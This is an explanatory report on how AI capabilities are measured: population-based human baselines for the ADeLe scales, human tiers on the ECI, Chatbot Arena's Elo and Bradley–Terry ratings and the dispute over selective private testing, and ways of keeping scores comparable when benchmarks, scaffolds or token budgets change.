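*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes using everyone alive as the reference population. It starts from ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a set of scales from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025).

ADeLe has 18 dimensions. Eleven are cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, and five are areas of knowledge. The other two are how unusual a task is and its volume, which depends on how long the task would take a competent person. A language model uses written rubrics to rate each question's demands on every dimension, from 0 to 5 or above. An abstract syllogism might be level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other minds. Microsoft's *ADeLe* defines a model's ability on a dimension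 as the demand level at which it has a 50% chance of success. Unlike an ECI score, this number doesn't change when evaluators test other models.

ADeLe is thus an absolute measure, but a level 3 in reasoning and a level 3 in knowledge have no common unit. Romero and colleagues use people to supply one. If p is the share of the world's population that would answer a question correctly under exam conditions, the question's level is

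L = −log_B(p)

The base B determines how much rarer success becomes with each level. With a base of 10, one person in ten can answer a level 1 question, one in a hundred a level 2 question and one in a thousand a level 3 question.

ADeLe's rubrics assumed a base of roughly 10 on every dimension, which can't be right for all of them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the Sally-Anne test might be level 4 for understanding other minds. The child has to realise that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, because she didn't see Anne move it. With a base of 10, fewer than one person in a thousand should pass a level 4 test, yet most children pass this one by about age five.

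To estimate the bases, Romero and colleagues collected text-only questions with known human success rates.

| Data set | People tested | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA, 2009 | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS, 2003 and 2011 | Pupils aged about 9–10 and 13–14, in up to 57 countries | 300 |
| ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests | Nearly 97,000 people, mostly students and about 75% in the US, plus later samples | 25 |
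| UK Biobank | 168,415 British adults from a study that recruited at ages 40 to 69 | 13 |
| ReliabilityBench | 189 residents of the US and UK | 401 |

None of these groups resembles the world's population, and they were tested under different conditions. UK Biobank's volunteers had two minutes to answer 13 questions, or about nine seconds each, so a low success rate there partly reflects time pressure.

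The researchers used five language models to extrapolate from the people who took the tests to the world population. They gave each model every question, along with a description of the people who had taken it and the share who got it right. For example, 19% of the PISA pupils could work out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps. The models then had to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen person anywhere in the world in 2025 would answer correctly, taking into account age, health, schooling and how much people forget after they leave school.

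### How well the extrapolation held up

Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues checked the method on a smaller problem. They gave the models the results of a subgroup, such as women or pupils from one country, and asked them to estimate the success rate of everyone who took the test.

On ICAR, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. Assuming that the whole group did as well as the subgroup gave an average error of about 7 points, so the language models helped. On PISA, the predictions were off by 9 to 11 points.

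On TIMSS, the language models were off by 12 to 16 points, while the simple assumption was off by about 13. The simple assumption also tracked question difficulty more closely, with a correlation of 0.83 against 0.53 to 0.71 for the language models. On this test, the extrapolation added little or made the estimates worse.

The average for TIMSS covers groups of countries with very different correlations. In a group that included the United States, England and Australia, the correlation was 0.59. In another that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, it was 0.02, which is no better than chance. Romero and colleagues see this difference as a useful measure of cultural distance. It is also a serious problem for a method that has to cover the whole world, since most people live outside the countries where it works best.

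The models' estimates for the world population also differed. For TIMSS questions, DeepSeek's estimates differed from the pupils' actual success rates by 9 points on average, and those of the other four models by 43 to 45 points. No data show which estimates are closer to the world population's true success rates, but the choice between them would greatly change the levels.

Even with these caveats, the estimated bases suggest that ADeLe's levels mean very different things on different dimensions. Romero and colleagues estimated the base for each dimension by fitting a line through the average difficulty at each level, using only questions where that dimension had the highest demand.

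| Dimension | Estimated base | How many times fewer people succeed at level 5 than at level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | about 1,000,000 |
| Attention | 17 | about 87,000 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | about 670 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 | about 9 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | about 2.5 |

The exact numbers are uncertain, especially at the top levels, which had few questions. But if they are roughly right, a model that gains one level in volume overtakes a far larger share of the people who were ahead of it than a model that gains one level in spatial reasoning.

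### Trends on the ADeLe scales

ADeLe scores are available for 21 language models. If we group the 18 dimensions into ten and plot the best models by release date, scores rise in all ten groups, and a straight line fits every group well except attention. There is no sign of a plateau or a sudden acceleration. On the volume scale, each level above the lowest represents about ten times as much human working time as the level below it, so a straight line means exponential growth in hours, as METR found.

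We can use 183 TIMSS questions for 13- and 14-year-olds to compare models with a hypothetical pupil who correctly answers every question that at least 20% of pupils got right and fails all the others. This pupil is roughly at the edge of the top fifth, although real pupils are less consistent. The best models overtook the hypothetical pupil between mid-2023 and mid-2024 on all seven groups of dimensions that allow the comparison. Since 2024 or 2025, they have also had the knowledge that most graduate-level questions require.

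The latest scores are the least reliable part of these trends. The best models now score above level 5 on every group, but ADeLe has no questions above level 5, so their scores depend on how consistently they answer easier ones. The tests use only text and no tools, and no Claude models are included. The straight lines also don't necessarily show steady improvement, because the rubrics don't guarantee that the levels are evenly spaced. With Romero and colleagues' bases, the same steady rise in level would mean rapid progress through the human population on one dimension and slow progress on another.

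### Human tiers on the ECI

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab placed groups of people on the ECI's original scale by treating each group as if it were a model. It took human scores from the papers that introduced each benchmark, sorted them into tiers and fitted them along with the AI scores.

| Group | Capability | When the best AI models reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
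| Skilled generalist (such as a PhD student outside their field) | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Not in this data |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Not in this data |

In this fit, Gemini 2.5 Pro has the same score as a domain expert, and GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, is between an expert and a committee at 2.81. The order of the tiers looks sensible only because the lab removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks. With all 38 included, the average human scored above the domain expert.

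The index's formula can rank ordinary people above skilled generalists when the two groups take different benchmarks. On SimpleBench, a set of commonsense puzzles that are hard for many models, nine ordinary people averaged 83.7%. On GPQA Diamond, skilled generalists scored 21.9%, below the 25% they would get by guessing. If the two benchmarks are equally difficult for AI models and both have a slope of 1, the formula places the ordinary people 1.6 units above that difficulty and the generalists 1.3 units below it, a gap of 2.9 units in the wrong direction. Most of the ordinary people would have failed GPQA too, but the index can't account for this because they never took it.

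More human data would reduce this error, and the lab's ranking did improve when it filled in plausible values for missing scores. But more data would not fix the deeper problem that people and models have different strengths. On a single scale, the more capable test-taker should do better on every benchmark, yet many people beat models on ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles and lose to the same models on GPQA. No pair of capability scores, one for the person and one for the model, can reproduce both results. Models also differ from one another in this way, but much less than they differ from people.

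A later version of the analysis gives each test-taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄:

expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Here g is the score from guessing, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and each a is the weight the benchmark gives to one ability. The four abilities roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long tasks on a computer, and older question-answering tests. A person can now be ahead of a model on puzzles and behind it on science.

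By summer 2026, the best models scored above every human tier on the science axis and at about the level of a skilled generalist on long computer tasks. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average human but not the experts. People appeared to be ahead on the older tests, but nobody had run the tests that define this axis on current models.

Only 6% of the possible scores existed, which was too few to produce these axes, so the analysis had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new releases tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs settled on a different solution that fitted the scores equally well, in which the best models are still below the average human on abstract puzzles. More human test results are needed to decide between the two solutions.

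### What a good human baseline needs

Many of the human scores in these comparisons come from few people. In the lab's list, the score for a visual puzzle test comes from three volunteers, and the score for a set of competition mathematics problems comes from one computer science PhD student. A review by Wei and colleagues, which Romero and colleagues cite, found that many human baselines are based on small or convenience samples, lack a margin of error, or come from people who answered different questions from the models.

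*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to describe the people behind a human baseline. The description should cover how many people took part, their qualifications, how the evaluators recruited them, and the incentives, resources and time they had. Unmotivated participants score too low, so a model appears to overtake people sooner than it does.

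Time limits have the same effect. On FrontierMath, about 40 strong mathematics students and specialists, working in teams with internet access, together solved 35% of the problems in four and a half hours. Problems like these often take experts hours each, so the same people would probably have solved more in a week. METR avoids part of this difficulty by recording how long its experts take.

Equal access to tools is hard to define. If a test is meant to measure memory for historical events, letting a model search the internet changes what the test measures. Burnell and colleagues let the designers of each test decide which tools to allow, but insist that people get the same tools as the AI system, which by 2026 could include another AI model.

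### When the people change

*AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI systems can build and improve AI agents. Two people attempted each task, with about four hours and access to Claude Code, a programming assistant, running Claude Opus 4.8. The AI system they were compared with also used Opus 4.8. It did worse than the better of the two people on most tasks, but neither side was consistently ahead.

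Comparing a model with people who use it is realistic for a company deciding whether its staff can leave a task to the model. It is a poor way to follow progress, because the gap between them measures what a person adds to the model rather than how capable the model is. If Opus 4.8's successor is much better, people who use it will probably improve as well, and the gap could stay the same even though both produce far better work.

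Schooling can shift the reference more slowly. With a base of 10, a question that 1% of people can answer is at level 2. If better education raises that share to 10%, the question falls to level 1, and a model that can only just answer it drops a level even though it hasn't changed. Romero and colleagues call the world population a moving target because it includes babies and people with dementia, so its make-up changes as societies age. Including these groups also makes the world population easier to beat than educated adults.

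One proposal is to use human data to set the scale and then keep that scale fixed, much as the metre was first based on measurements of the Earth but no longer depends on them. A difference in scores between two model generations then reflects a change in the models, provided that evaluators compare both generations with the same people, tested in the same period and under the same conditions.

### When no person can match the model

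Even a random sample of 1,000 people has only about a 0.15% chance of including someone with a one-in-680,000 ability. Burnell and colleagues therefore warn that a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty would still need further scrutiny. They also considered using the best score in the sample as the threshold, but its margin of error is hard to estimate.

Competitions allow comparison with rarer levels of human skill. Canary Institute's *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* estimates how rare each level of success in school mathematics is among the 4.1 million Americans born in a typical year. About 7,000 a year (1 in 600) qualify for the AIME contest, a level OpenAI's o1 reached in 2024. Six make the national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (1 in 680,000), and about one every two years gets a perfect score at the Olympiad (1 in 8 million). In July 2026,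 AI systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu also got perfect scores under official grading.

The Canary Institute converts these frequencies into IQ equivalents by assuming that mathematical ability follows a normal curve. On this conversion, the best AI systems rose from 170 in 2024, when AlphaProof reached the level of a national team member, to 177 in 2026. However, the rules set the team size at six, so a country with a tenth as many births would also send six people, and its team members would be 1 in 68,000 even if they were just as good. Many talented teenagers also never enter. The ladder gives a rough idea of level, but the gaps between its levels depend largely on how the competitions work.

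It also has no level above a perfect score. Romero and colleagues' scale has a limit too, though a higher one. If exactly one of the roughly 8 billion people alive can answer a question, it is at level 9.9 with a base of 10, or 6.6 with a base of 32. If nobody can, the share of people who can answer is zero and the level is undefined. Percentiles likewise stop rising once a model outperforms everyone, however much its successors improve.

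The Canary Institute describes one proposal for this stage, in which an AI system writes questions that human experts can't answer even with tools, but whose answers they can easily check. A reader objected that a system can produce such questions without much ability. For instance, a program can scramble a secret number with a one-way function and ask for the number back. The answer would be easy to check but impossible to find in a reasonable time, and the program would need no mathematical insight.

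## Scoring models against each other

Even when no person can match the best models, evaluators can compare the models with one another. Someone gives two models the same request and picks the better answer, and a formula turns many such choices into ratings. This method needs no answer key, and the ratings have no maximum.

### From wins to ratings

The standard formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Each model has a strength ξ, and the probability that A beats B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

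P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

This is the ECI's curve with an opponent in place of a benchmark. Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same curve in different units:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−100/400) is 0.56, so A wins 1/(1 + 0.56) of the time, or 64%.

| Rating gap | Stronger model wins |
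|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 34 | 55% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Artificial Analysis reported a gain of about 90 points for GPT-6 Astra, which on this scale means it would beat its predecessor in about 63% of comparisons.

Ratings also predict results between models that haven't been compared directly. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 points above C, A should beat C 76% of the time. The prediction fails if C is good at the kind of request that A handles badly, because a single number per model can't represent this. Equal rating gaps multiply the odds of winning by the same factor, but they don't necessarily reflect equal differences in capability.

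### How a chatbot arena works

The best-known ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a public website that the research organisation LMSYS launched in 2023. A separate company now runs it under the name Arena, previously LMArena. In the procedure described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a visitor types any request, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had collected 9.2 million votes on 427 models.

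At first the site updated ratings after every vote, as chess federations do after every game. The winner gains K × (1 − P) points, where P is its predicted chance of winning, and the loser drops by the same amount. With K set to 32, a model gains 16 points for beating an equally rated opponent and about 3 for beating one rated 400 points lower. This method gives recent games more weight, which suits chess players because their strength changes.

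A given version of an AI model doesn't change between games, so their order shouldn't affect its rating. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that the site therefore switched to fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once. This method finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. The average ratings stayed very similar, but the margins of error became more accurate.

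The operators also give less weight to votes on pairs that the site shows often, so that popular pairings don't dominate the fit. In May 2026 the site began to use votes from a new source. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports two biases in these votes: voters favoured the answer on the left, and models did better if a model from the same developer had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term to the formula to correct for each one.

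### Why the pool needs an unchanged model

Suppose three models have ratings of 1,100, 1,000 and 900, and their developers replace each with a new version that is 100 points stronger. The first model still beats the second 64% of the time and the third 76% of the time, so the fitted ratings are again 1,100, 1,000 and 900, even though every model has improved.

If the old second model stays in the pool at 1,000, its successor beats it 64% of the time. The program then rates the new versions at 1,200, 1,100 and 1,000, which shows the progress.

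This works only if someone fixes one model's rating to set the zero, as with the ECI, and that model stays the same. If a developer improved it in place, every other model would seem to get worse. Arena appears to fix the rating of Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, at exactly 1,114, with no margin of error.

Developers sometimes change a model without changing its name. The site at first pooled votes for two versions of GPT-4, from March and June 2023. When LMSYS separated them, the March version had a rating of 1,201 and the June version 1,152. LMSYS could not immediately tell whether voters really preferred the older version or whether the voters had changed, so it brought the March version back and collected new votes.

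The ratings do show growth when the pool includes old versions. According to Arena, the average rating of the top five models rose from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500 less than three years later. That gap implies that today's leaders would beat those of 2023 about 94% of the time. Arena retires most old models, so few visitors see such a pairing, and the estimate is based largely on chains of comparisons through the models in between.

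Votes on whether an answer is acceptable can shift over time even when votes on which answer is better do not. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanged models between May 2023 and August 2024. In fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair. When voters chose a winner, the stronger model's share of wins showed no trend in 2024.

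Across the whole site, the average model of August 2024 had an expected score of about 78% against the average model of May 2023, a gain of roughly 220 Elo points. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end, so a developer that tracked only satisfaction would have seen almost no progress. Changes in who voted can't be the whole explanation, because the same voters became harsher over time.

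Unchanged models can also be used to correct this drift. For each model, Chen and colleagues used the other models' pairs to estimate how much harsher voters had become each month, then subtracted that estimate from the model's own results. The average upward trend fell from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month.

### Private testing and selective submission

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta had 27 private variants on the site shortly before releasing Llama 4. A developer could test many variants and publish only the best result.

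Even if all the variants are equally good, the best result will be too high because it is probably the luckiest. In a test of this effect, two identical copies of one model received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different variants of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap. With margins of about 20 points each, chance could easily produce a 17-point gap. But this doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that can publish the higher of two noisy results benefits from the noise.

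The two sides disagree most about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated a benefit of about 100 points for ten variants in one part of the paper and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena replied that these numbers depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. It estimated a benefit of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

LMArena's estimate, the smaller figure, is about right for luck alone. On average, the best of 50 equally good variants lands about 2.2 standard errors above its true rating. With a few thousand votes, ratings on the current leaderboard have a margin of error of about 10 points, or a standard error of about 5, so the expected gain is 11 points. With the wider margins in the researchers' own test, the best of 27 identical variants would gain about 20 points.

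Twenty points matter at the top of the table. On 22 November 2026, only 19 points separated third place from fifteenth.

As LMArena says, luck affects a variant's score less as new votes arrive after release, but a real difference between variants still affects it. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is good, but that depends on what makes the variant win. In an April 2025 statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said that Meta's Llama 4 entry was a "customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena then added the version that Meta had released to the public.

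Developers can also train on the requests that visitors type. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. When the researchers raised the share of such data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model gained little on other tasks.

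LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result isn't direct evidence about human votes. The size of the effect on the live site is unknown, but ArenaHard's rankings closely match the site's, so the experiment is a good reason to suspect that a rating can rise without a comparable gain in general ability.

Most of the researchers worked at or with Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained that the site showed its model too rarely. LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said any developer could test variants, and that it had helped Cohere test nine.

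The operators have since changed several rules. Since September 2025, they have marked a privately tested model's rating as "preliminary" until the model has received enough votes after its release. Their policy at that time still showed higher-rated models more often (LMArena, 2025). The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, typically gives publicly available models an equal chance of appearing. Arena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired.

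Developers may still test several private variants and withdraw them, and Arena shares those results only with the developer. Arena has therefore not adopted the researchers' main recommendation, which was to publish every result. The new rules reduce how much developers gain from luck, but developers can still choose the variant that Arena's voters like best.

### Rank and time in first place

A rank is easy to report but contains less information than a rating. Cherry AI's *Model Rankings* (2026), an automatic copy of Arena's table, listed Claude Opus 4.6 in second place in February 2026 with 1,503 points. By 22 November its rating had fallen only slightly, to 1,496, but it ranked 13th because eleven new entries had passed it.

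All eleven came from Google, Meta and Anthropic, and several were versions of the same model family. Anthropic had eight of the top fifteen places, partly because Arena lists some models twice, with different amounts of reasoning. A developer that releases more versions pushes its rivals down the table even if its best model is no better.

Arena now publishes each model's rank with a rank spread, the range of positions that the margins of error allow. In mid-November the model in ninth place could have been anywhere from 4th to 20th. The models in first and fifteenth place were 34 points apart on 22 November, so voters would prefer the leader to the fifteenth-place model only 55% of the time.

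Time in first place has similar problems. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports how long each model led Epoch AI's index. GPT-4 led for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in early 2024. The lead then changed 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months.

The lead can change more often without progress becoming faster. Suppose two developers each improve by 15 index points a year and take turns releasing models. The lead changes every three months if each releases a model every six months, and about every two weeks if each releases one every month. The frontier rises at the same average rate in both cases.

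GPT-4's long lead is good evidence that it was far ahead of its rivals when it appeared. The later, shorter leads suggest closer competition and more frequent releases. Some of the short leads may also reflect errors in the index, since a trend of 15 points a year would put a developer that overtakes a rival after seven weeks only about two points ahead.

### Lag in months

A gap in points is hard to interpret without knowing how quickly the leading models are improving, so analysts often convert it into a time lag. The lag is the time since the leading models first reached the follower's current level.

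Arena's ratings can be used to estimate how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trail the best model. In mid-November 2026, the top rating was 1,526. The highest-rated model with the permissive MIT licence was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, at 1,482. The 44-point gap means that voters would prefer the top model to GLM-5.3 about 56% of the time.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first model to reach roughly that level. It joined the leaderboard on 18 November 2025 and was rated 1,486 the following February. GLM-5.3 joined on 19 August 2026, nine months after Gemini 3 Pro. By late November 2026 the lag had grown to twelve months, because no better model with that licence had appeared. A lag grows daily until the follower releases something better, so an estimate made just after a release makes the follower look much closer than one made just before the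 next.

The estimate for Chinese developers is similar. Their highest-rated model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, scored 1,487, level with Gemini 3 Pro. Kimi K3 was already on another Arena leaderboard by 27 July 2026, which suggests a lag of about eight months at that point and about twelve by late November.

Small rating errors can change these lags by months. GLM-5.3's rating has a margin of error of 5 points. If its true level were slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's, it would instead be compared with Claude Opus 4.6, which joined in February 2026, and the lag at GLM-5.3's release would fall from nine months to about six. The estimates also reflect only what visitors prefer in everyday chat, and a model can be further behind on long programming tasks.

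A follower's lag in months can shrink even when it isn't catching up in points, because the lag also depends on how fast the frontier is rising. Suppose a follower is 8 points behind on the ECI, and the frontier has been rising by 15 points a year. The frontier was at the follower's level 8/15 of a year ago, so the lag is 6.4 months. If the frontier speeds up to 30 points a year and the follower keeps up, staying 8 points behind, the lag falls to 3.2 months.

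The opposite can happen when the leader stalls. Suppose the frontier stops rising when the lag is 6.4 months, and the follower halves the gap to 4 points over the next six months. The frontier was at the follower's new level 3.2 months before it stalled, so the lag is now 9.2 months, even though the gap in points has shrunk. The gap in points measures how much stronger the leader is, while the lag measures how long a capability stays exclusive.

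### Growth compared with peers

Ranks and lags compare models' levels of performance. To compare growth, we have to decide which other models' gains are a fair reference, because a gain of 10 points may be ordinary for a developer that can copy published methods and exceptional for one at the frontier.

Education researchers face the same problem with pupils who start the year at different levels. Damian Betebenner's student growth percentiles, which many American states have used, compare each pupil with others who had the same earlier scores:

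1. Find the pupils with the same earlier test scores.
2. Put them in order of their current scores.
3. Report the percentage that the pupil outperforms.

In symbols, for a pupil who scored *x* last year and *y* this year, the growth percentile is

100 × P(current score < y | earlier score = x)

Few pupils have exactly the same earlier scores, so statisticians use quantile regression. For any set of earlier scores, this method estimates the current score that a given percentage of pupils fall below. A pupil whose score matches the estimate for 70% has a growth percentile of 70.

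Like the human percentiles, a growth percentile doesn't change if the scale is stretched.

A developer can rank high on growth among peers that started at the same score and still have a weaker model than a developer that ranks low in its own group. Suppose ten developers' best models each score 130 on the ECI. A year later, one developer's best model scores 150, higher than those of eight of the other nine, which puts the developer at about the 89th percentile for growth. Four other developers started at 155, and the slowest of them is now at 160. It has the lowest growth in its group, but its model still scores 10 points higher than the faster-growing developer's.

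Arena has published the full dated history of its leaderboards, so part of the data for such a measure already exists. But several things that schools can take for granted are missing:

- **A continuing subject.** A pupil takes both tests, whereas a released model normally stays the same. Analysts would have to follow a developer's best model, and decide what to do with specialised models and developers that stop releasing any.
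- **Enough peers.** A state has thousands of pupils at each level. At the top of Arena's table, three companies hold the first fifteen places, so a percentile for the leader would mean almost nothing. The method is better suited to the middle of the field.
- **Equal intervals between tests.** Schools test every spring, but developers release models at irregular times. Analysts would have to compare the best model that each developer had on the same two dates.
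- **Accurate starting scores.** If an unlucky first test places a model at 127 when its true level is 130, the analysis will compare it with weaker peers and credit it with growth that didn't happen.

Growth percentiles also can't show whether the whole field is speeding up. If every developer's annual gain doubled, each would keep its place among its peers, and the median would still be 50.

A fixed comparison group solves this problem, as an unchanged model does for Elo ratings. Analysts could compare this year's gains with those of developers that started from the same level two years earlier, rather than with one another. If most developers now scored above the earlier group's 50th percentile, growth from that level would have sped up. This could still be because followers have more published research and better open models to learn from. The comparison would also be impossible at the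 frontier, where no developer has started from the same level before.

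## Keeping results comparable when the tests change

We can compare developers' gains over two years only if the scores at the start and end are on the same scale, and few AI tests stay the same for that long. Evaluators correct faulty questions, add harder ones and replace the software that runs the models. Linking puts results from different tests, or different versions of one test, on a common scale, but it adds its own error.

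### How to link two versions

To link two tests, evaluators need questions that appear on both or test-takers who take both. Schools mostly rely on common questions, because pupils keep learning between tests. AI evaluators can also use common test-takers, because a stored model's capabilities don't change. Epoch AI links the ECI's benchmarks this way.

With common questions, the procedure has three steps:

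1. Fit each test separately, which gives every question a difficulty on that test's own scale.
2. Compare the two difficulties of each common question. Suppose they average 0.2 on the old scale and −0.4 on the new one.
3. The questions haven't changed, so the new scale must run 0.6 lower. Add 0.6 to every ability measured on it.

The size of the shift always varies somewhat among the common questions. If there are 25 of them and their shifts have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the average shift, called the linking error, is 0.5/√25, or 0.1.

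Common test-takers, meaning models that have taken both tests, can link the two in a similar way. Suppose model P scored 65 on the old test before its developer retired P, and its successor, N, scores 65 on the new test. Four other models have taken both tests.

| Model | Old test | New test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 33 | 9 |
| B | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| C | 58 | 53 | 5 |
| D | 66 | 55 | 11 |

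On average, models score 10 points lower on the new test. N's 65 therefore corresponds to 75 on the old scale, a gain of 10 points over P. But the differences range from 5 to 15, so the average has a standard error of about 2. If P's and N's own scores each have a sampling error of 1, the standard error of the gain is

√(1² + 1² + 2²) = 2.4

The 95% interval for the gain runs from about 5 to 15 points. If we ignored the linking error, the standard error would be 1.4 and the interval would run from about 7 to 13. Longer tests would do little to narrow the wider interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only four models to estimate the shift. Running P on the new test would have avoided the linking error, which is a good reason to test old models again before their developers withdraw them.

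A wrong shift affects every model on the new test equally. If evaluators added 10 points when the true shift was 8, all the linked scores would be 2 points too high, and the error would look like industry-wide progress on the day the new version came out. A single shift also works only if a point represents the same difference in ability on both tests. If strong and weak models are 20 points apart on the old test and 10 on the new one, evaluators have to stretch the new scores as well as shift them.

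Each new version adds another link. If the links have independent errors of 2 points each, the standard error of the total gain after *k* links is √(2 + 4k), which is 3.2 points after two links, 4.2 after four and 5.8 after eight. If models gain 10 points per version, the standard error after four links is still only about a tenth of the 40-point total gain. A longer history doesn't make it easier to tell whether the latest version's gain was larger than the previous one's. The errors may also all be in the same direction, in which case the link errors alone add up to 8 points after four links instead of 4.

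### The reading scores that fell in 1986

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested samples of American pupils since 1969. Its 1986 results showed such a sharp drop in reading scores at ages 9 and 17 over two years that it seemed implausible. The organisers had kept many of the reading questions but changed the booklets, so pupils saw the questions in a different order, next to material from other subjects and under different time limits.

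In 1988, the organisers gave the 1984 and 1986 versions to comparable random groups of pupils. They found that changes to the booklets explained much of the apparent fall. Albert Beaton and Rebecca Zwick, who led the investigation, concluded that anyone measuring change should keep the measure the same.

NAEP has since kept a long-term trend assessment, with stable questions and procedures, alongside a main assessment that it updates more freely. AI evaluators can't easily copy this arrangement because AI benchmarks soon saturate, whereas national reading averages move slowly enough that the same test can last for decades. Evaluators have to change their benchmarks, so they need to know how each change affects scores.

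### Corrections, scaffolds and budgets

Correcting a test can raise scores even if no model has improved. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the original FrontierMath Tier 4 problems, or 31%. Epoch AI later removed seven problems from the test. If GPT-5.2 Pro had solved none of those seven, the same 15 solutions would now give it a score of 37%. Changing how answers are graded can also raise scores. In August, when Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the AI models that grade answers for its index, scores rose slightly and the rankings stayed largely the same.

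An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. In January 2026, METR published a comparison of five models run on the same tasks with Vivaria, its own software, and with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes with Vivaria to 6.0 with Inspect, and o3's fell from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Only GPT-4o and o3 had statistically significant differences in their average scores across tasks, so some of this variation is noise.

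Because scaffolds help some models more than others, evaluators can't correct for a new scaffold by adding the same amount to every score. They could use one scaffold for all models, but it might handicap a model whose developer trained it with different tools. METR instead tries scaffolds on a small development set and picks one that suits the model. This probably gives a better estimate of what each model can do, but some of the measured improvement may then come from better scaffolds rather than better models.

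Scores also depend on the computing budget. Claude Sonnet 4.5 more than doubled its score on the mock AIME when it could reason before answering. The UK AI Security Institute limits each attempt at its cybersecurity tasks to 2.5 million tokens. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks even with this limit. Without it, success rates would be so high that the institute could no longer calculate reliable time horizons.

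Even a fixed token cap can affect the measured gap between two generations, because a model that needs many tokens to finish a task will gain more from a higher cap than one that works concisely. Testing each model at several caps would show how large this effect is.

### Different models behind one name

Linking through common test-takers fails if the test-takers change. On 31 July 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 scored 50 on its index, 10 points above the previous DeepSeek V4 Flash. Only the date distinguishes the two names, so an analyst who left it out would mistake them for one model with two very different scores.

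If the developer of model C in the worked example had likewise improved it by 10 points before the new test and nobody had noticed, the estimated shift and N's estimated gain over P would both be 2.5 points too small. If C were the only model linking the tests, both would be 10 points too small.

The company that hosts a model can also affect its results. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis launched an index of endpoints (the services through which customers reach a model) under the title "Same Model, Different Accuracy". Evaluators can avoid both problems by storing the weights of a few open models and running them on their own computers. A closed model's developer, however, can withdraw or alter it at any time.

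### Leaked questions make a test easier

If developers train on a test's questions, even by accident, those questions will be easier for newer models than they were for older ones. Education researchers call this item drift. It also happens in schools, for instance when teachers start covering the topic of an old exam question.

Leaks do the most damage when they affect the questions that link two tests. Suppose two versions share 20 equally difficult questions, and a new model is as capable as an old one that got 10 of them right. Five of the questions have leaked, and the new model answers all five correctly along with, on average, half of the other 15. Its expected score is 12.5 out of 20, or 62.5%, which is a false gain of 0.51 in log-odds over the old model.

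As in the ECI, the error also spreads to models that have never seen the leaked questions. The link places the new version's other questions 0.51 too high, so later models that take them are also rated 0.51 too high. If some of the common questions leak before every update, these errors will add up in the same direction.

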